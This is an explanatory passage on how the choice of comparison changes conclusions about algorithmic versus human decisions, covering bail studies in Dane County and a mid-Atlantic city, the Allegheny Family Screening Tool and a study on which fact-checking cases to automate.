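The difference between these results makes it hard to predict how many people would refuse a binding algorithm in a real workplace. Participants in these experiments could refuse freely, whereas an employer may require staff to use the algorithm. When Zalando blocked its managers' discounts, they could not reject its pricing algorithm. Such a company doesn't need to allow overrides to keep the algorithm in use, although staff may still resist in other ways, such as leaving or supplying poor data.

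## How the choice of comparison changes the conclusion

Two studies of bail decisions seem to disagree about whether an algorithm should decide alone. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the algorithm alone would have been needlessly harsh in Wisconsin. The findings may differ partly because the studies made different comparisons and partly because the two courts differ.

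### The Dane County trial

The Wisconsin experiment took place in Dane County, where a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or set cash bail. The county's tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date and of a new crime, and adds a warning flag for violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw this recommendation in a random half of 1,891 first-arrest cases.

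| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| All | | 943 | 948 |
| Share in disagreement | | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Showing the judge the recommendation moved decisions closer to it, but the share of people who got cash bail stayed at about 25 percent. Any improvement therefore had to come from changing who got cash bail, but neither kind of error changed significantly. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. Seeing the recommendation did not clearly help the judge decide when to depart from it in either group.

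The tool alone would have set cash bail in 36 percent of the cases. Even under the most favorable assumption about the missing outcomes, it would have imposed needless cash bail much more often than the judge did. It would not clearly have prevented more crime. When the two errors were weighted equally, the comparison of total errors was inconclusive overall, but the tool did significantly worse than the unaided judge for non-white defendants.

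Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the loss ratios at which the data favor the unaided judge. The published article gives this result only for new crimes, where the ratio must be at least 1.78. The results for the other two outcomes appear in their October 2024 preprint.

| Outcome counted as misconduct | Data favor the unaided judge when ℓ is at least |
|---|---|
| Missed court date | 1.63 |
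| Any new crime | 1.78 |
| New violent crime | 0.35 |

Some of these thresholds are easier to accept than others. Many people would agree that needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, but fewer would say that it is 1.78 times as bad as a new crime. For violent crime, the data favor the judge unless the crime is more than about three times as bad as needless cash bail, and many people would say that it is.

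The violent-crime threshold is low partly because violent crime is rare. In round numbers, the tool would set cash bail for 36 people in 100 and the judge for 25. If 5 in 100 would commit a violent crime after release, at least 31 of the tool's 36 decisions to set cash bail are needless, compared with at most 25 of the judge's. Compared with the judge, the tool therefore makes at least 6 more needless decisions and prevents at most 5 more violent crimes.

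Ben-Michael and colleagues also say in the preprint's introduction that the tool made significantly more errors than the judge on missed court dates, but their results section includes this finding only for violent crime. The results section fits better with a threshold above 1 for missed court dates. All these results are interim and cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method.

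### Can both bail studies be right?

The two studies differ in what they estimate, in how they handle missing outcomes, and in which outcome they emphasize.

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's cut-off | as issued | moved to match each judge's release rate |
| Measure | both kinds of error, weighted by ℓ | misconduct among people released |
| Harsh decision | cash bail, even if the person pays it | staying in jail, including for lack of bail money |
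| Missing outcomes | bounds | extrapolation from differences between judges |
| Main outcome | new crime | missed court date or new arrest |

The first two rows can support opposite conclusions about the same court. In the invented court, the algorithm as issued jails 165 people needlessly and the judges jail 130, so a researcher could truthfully report that the algorithm is needlessly harsh. Another researcher could compare the two at equal release rates and truthfully report that the judges do worse, because 14.0 percent of the people they release commit misconduct, compared with 13.3 percent for the algorithm.

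A similar effect may have occurred in Dane County, where the tool would have set cash bail for about 10 more people in every 100 than the judge did. If the tool ranked people as well as the judge, and 3 of those 10 would have committed a crime, it would still have set cash bail needlessly for 7 more people. A same-rate comparison would remove this effect. Ben-Michael and colleagues could make that comparison, because the method they use works for any rule based on the scores, but they report results only for the recommendations as issued.

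But the cut-off can't explain the whole disagreement. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool as issued would have released slightly more people than the judges did, with less misconduct among those released. Using Dane County's cut-off rule there would not have changed the conclusion. The choice of outcome probably doesn't explain the city's result either, because most judges there did worse than the algorithm whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests.

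That leaves differences in the places, the tools and the judges, which no choice of estimand can remove. In the city, an estimated 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. A county whose judges resembled that 10 percent could get Dane County's result from the same comparison. Nobody has calculated the same quantity in both courts, which would be necessary to find out how much each difference matters.

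Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave Llama 3, an open large language model, the same facts that the tool uses and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge and would have set needless cash bail more often. Llama 3 is far behind current models. The researchers also prompted it to weigh needless incarceration against the risk of misconduct without giving it a loss ratio or target release rate, so the result depends on a cut-off that nobody chose.

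### How error costs reverse a ranking

People who accept every number in a study can still disagree about which policy is better if they weigh the errors differently. The table gives the total loss of four policies in the invented court.

| Policy | ℓ = 1/5 | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm as issued | 123 | 255 | 420 |
| Algorithm at the judges' release rate | 125 | 225 | 350 |
| Human with algorithm | 131 | 235 | 365 |
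| Human alone | 146.6 | 261 | 404 |

As ℓ rises from 1/5 to 2, the algorithm as issued falls from best to worst. It releases the fewest people, which is an advantage when the main concern is misconduct but not when it is needless detention.

Judges who see the recommendation do better than the algorithm as issued only if ℓ is above 3/7. Unaided judges make 28 more releases that end in misconduct than the algorithm does and 22 fewer needless detentions, so they do better only if ℓ is above 28/22, or about 1.27. If ℓ is between 3/7 and 1.27, the court should prefer the algorithm to unaided judges, but should still let judges who have seen its recommendation overrule it.

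Some rankings don't depend on how the two kinds of error are weighted. In this court, seeing the recommendation reduces both, so it helps at any weighting. Reporting the two error rates separately, rather than as a single rate, lets readers check whether their own values would change the conclusion.

The Dane County thresholds differ in meaning from the 3/7 threshold for the invented algorithm. Below 3/7, the invented algorithm is better than the judges, but below 1.78, the Dane County data don't show whether the tool or the unaided judge is better at avoiding errors about new crime. The data did not favor the tool at any ratio that Ben-Michael and colleagues tested.

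### One child-welfare tool, two alternatives

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child-welfare workers decide which reports of suspected neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has helped them by giving each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if the county did not investigate, and whether the child would enter foster care within two years if it did.

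*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. The county then told the researchers that its own analysis used different data and exclusions. An *Extended Analysis* of the same paper (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations with the county's new data.

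| | Original data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone: Black and white children investigated | 71.0% and 51.0% | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Gap in percentage points | 20.0 | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool: Black and white children investigated | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.0 | 7.1 |
| Accuracy, algorithm alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers with the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

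In both analyses, the racial gap is less than half as large when workers make the final decision. The accuracy result reversed between the two analyses, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data show whether the tool or the workers are more accurate.

The racial gap is easier to calculate than accuracy because it requires only the scores, the decisions and each child's recorded race, while accuracy also requires outcomes. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the county removed the child within two years or received another report within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. But they had to judge the hypothetical rule by what happened after the workers' decisions.

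Suppose the tool recommends investigating a family and the worker decides not to. Without an investigation, the county is less likely to remove the child, so the recommendation can look like a false alarm even if an investigation would have uncovered serious neglect. The family may also be more likely to be reported again, which would make the tool look right. The overall error could go in either direction, and it arises in the cases where the tool and the worker disagree, which are the cases the comparison depends on.

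Workers were also trying to predict something different from what the tool predicted. Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 of them, who looked mainly for immediate danger, such as a child left alone or a home without food. Several thought the tool's outcomes, foster care and repeat reports, were poor measures of abuse, since divorced parents, for example, sometimes report each other in retaliation. A worker could be good at identifying children in danger and still score badly on those outcomes.

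A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that decisions improved, because workers could narrow it by leaving endangered Black children without help or by investigating white families needlessly. The comparison also depends on the cut-off. Cheng and colleagues chose 15 partly because it gave an overall investigation rate close to the workers'. The rates no longer match in the new data, where the rule would investigate about 59 percent of the Black and white children and the workers investigated about 47 percent. In the original data, workers had a smaller gap than the rule at every cut-off from 10 upward, although the difference between the two gaps was nearly at its largest at 15.

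Some of the disagreements were not overrides, because workers did not always see the scores used in the analysis. Until December 2017, a technical fault gave some reports the wrong score, and the analysis uses the corrected scores.

The tool looks better when the alternative is having no tool. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) compared workers who had the tool with workers in the same county before its introduction. Using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019, they estimate that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 percentage points, from about 11, and the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 points, or nearly half.

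Workers may have reduced the algorithm's disparity while the algorithm also reduced theirs. Both studies examine workers who have the tool, but Cheng and colleagues compare them with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compare them with workers who don't have it. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone "purely theoretical" because the county never meant the tool to decide without people. That is a fair objection if the question is whether introducing the tool was wise. But Cheng and colleagues were addressing the worry that a county short of money might later automate the decisions, and the tool alone is the right comparison for that.

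The before-and-after estimate has weaknesses too. It assumes that the racial gap would have followed the same trend without the tool, although Rittenhouse and colleagues found similar trends before the tool arrived. In the new data that Stapleton and colleagues used, the gap fell only from 7.8 to 7.1 points. Those figures start in 2015, count children instead of reports, and don't adjust for changes in the kinds of report. Rittenhouse's coauthors Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also helped develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful.

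A randomized experiment avoids the problem of trends. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports one in which giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children. Black children made up only 4 percent of the children in that setting, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, so the result may not apply in Allegheny County. Children also had fewer hospitalizations for injury when workers had access to the score. Injury hospitalizations are a better measure for judging the decisions than foster care placements, because they are closer to the harm that investigations should prevent and the agency doesn't decide them.

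### Which comparison suits which decision

The table lists six decisions an organization might face and the comparison each one needs. The figures come from the invented court, with ℓ = 1, and exclude the cost of reviews.

| Decision | Comparison | Invented court | Hard to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep human review | human with algorithm against the algorithm alone | review avoids 20 errors | how people jailed by harsh overrides would have behaved |
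| Restrict overrides | the overrides a rule would remove against the algorithm's decisions in those cases | requiring a signature for lenient overrides avoids 4 errors | which overrides would disappear |
| Move the cut-off | the same system at the old and new cut-offs | the algorithm alone goes from 255 errors to 213 | how judges would respond to the new recommendations |
| Show the recommendation | human with algorithm against human alone | showing it avoids 26 errors | whether the effect changes with habit |
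| Withdraw the tool | people who keep it against people who have lost it | withdrawal adds 26 errors at first, if judges are used to the tool | whether judges readjust over later months |
| Automate some cases | the automatic decision against human with algorithm, for each group of cases | automating the 700 recommended releases avoids 40 errors | how people jailed in that group would have behaved |

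The Dane County trial was designed to answer the question in the fourth row and gives a range of answers for the first. The same-rate comparison in the mid-Atlantic city estimates the combined effect of ending human review and moving the cut-off. A court that can make only one of these changes needs a different estimate.

An organization can also apply these comparisons to part of its caseload. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for the best simple rule for when to show the recommendation in Dane County. Their rule shows it only when the tool flags a risk of violence and the other two scores are fairly high. Compared with never showing it, this more complicated policy would lower the error rate by only about 1 percentage point.

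### Automating some cases

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) proposes a way to choose which cases to automate without running an experiment on every possible arrangement, even though people may behave differently under each one. The method needs an AI system that gives each case a probability and is *calibrated*, meaning that the predicted outcome occurs in 80 percent of the cases given a probability of 80 percent.

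If x is the probability that a statement is true, the automatic decision is to call the statement true when x is above one half and false when it is below. This decision is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). The researchers measure V(x), the share of cases people get right after seeing x. The organization should automate cases where max(x, 1 − x) is higher than V(x) and leave the rest to people.

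These invented figures show how the comparison works.

| AI's probability that a statement is true | Automatic decision right | People right after seeing it | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97% | 90% | the AI |
| 55% | 55% | 72% | people |
| 4% | 96% | 91% | the AI |

The researchers don't need to know why people go wrong, because V(x) includes the effects of distrusting the AI, trusting it too much or not paying attention. But the method assumes that V(x) stays the same when the organization changes which cases it automates. This assumption could fail if people who received only difficult cases became tired or started to distrust an AI that always seemed unsure.

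Agarwal and colleagues tested the assumption with an online fact-checking task. They estimated V(x), used it to predict how accurate five arrangements would be, and then tried all five. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

The best arrangement automated the cases in which the AI was confident and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probability. Hiding the probability in those remaining cases made no detectable difference. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, rather than from having both work on the same case. When the AI was confident, people gave too much weight to their own judgment and would have done better to follow it.

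The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model of mid-2026. Because V(x) describes people, they could reuse it and change only how often the AI gives each probability. The best arrangement would still send a substantial share of cases to people, though a much smaller one than before, and it would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. On accuracy grounds, there is therefore almost no case left for keeping people involved in this task.

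A bail court could use the same idea with losses in place of accuracy. At each level of risk, it would compare the judges' average loss with the loss from automatic release or automatic detention, whichever is lower. But unlike fact-checkers, who can look up whether each statement was true, a court can't observe what the people it jailed would have done if released.

The court can still tell from its files that automating the 300 recommended detentions would add 60 errors, since this would end only lenient overrides. For the 700 recommended releases, it can tell only that the effect of automation would lie between 100 fewer errors and 100 more. A court would probably find automatic release easier to accept than automatic detention, and so be more likely to consider it, but the files provide less information about its effect.

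### When the law requires a human decision

Even where a judge must make the final decision, estimating how well the algorithm would do alone can help decide how hard to press people to follow it. In Allegheny County, scores of 18 or more generally lead to an investigation unless a supervisor overrides this default. In the original data, supervisors overrode it for 21 percent of the children with such scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the narrowing of the racial gap came mostly from high-risk reports, where the default usually applies. A county considering such a default should want to know how well the tool would do alone in those cases, because the default moves decisions toward the tool's recommendations. Even then, the benefit depends on which decisions people change.

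The Dane County results give a reason not to press judges to follow more recommendations for cash bail. They also suggest testing a more lenient cut-off, which the county could do while leaving every decision to the judge. If the algorithm alone would make fewer errors, the difference is one drawback of legally requiring a judge to decide. Lawmakers could weigh it against reasons for human decisions that an error count leaves out, such as having someone who can be held accountable for the result.

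The estimate is less useful for choosing between tools. Suppose one tool would make 250 errors alone but mostly repeats what judges can see in the file, while another would make 270 but draws on records that judges never receive. The second could help judges more, and showing each tool's recommendations to judges in a random set of cases would test this. The format of the advice may matter less. In the fact-checking experiment, when people had to make every decision, seeing the AI's exact probability made them significantly more accurate than having no AI, and a three-level signal worked about as well.
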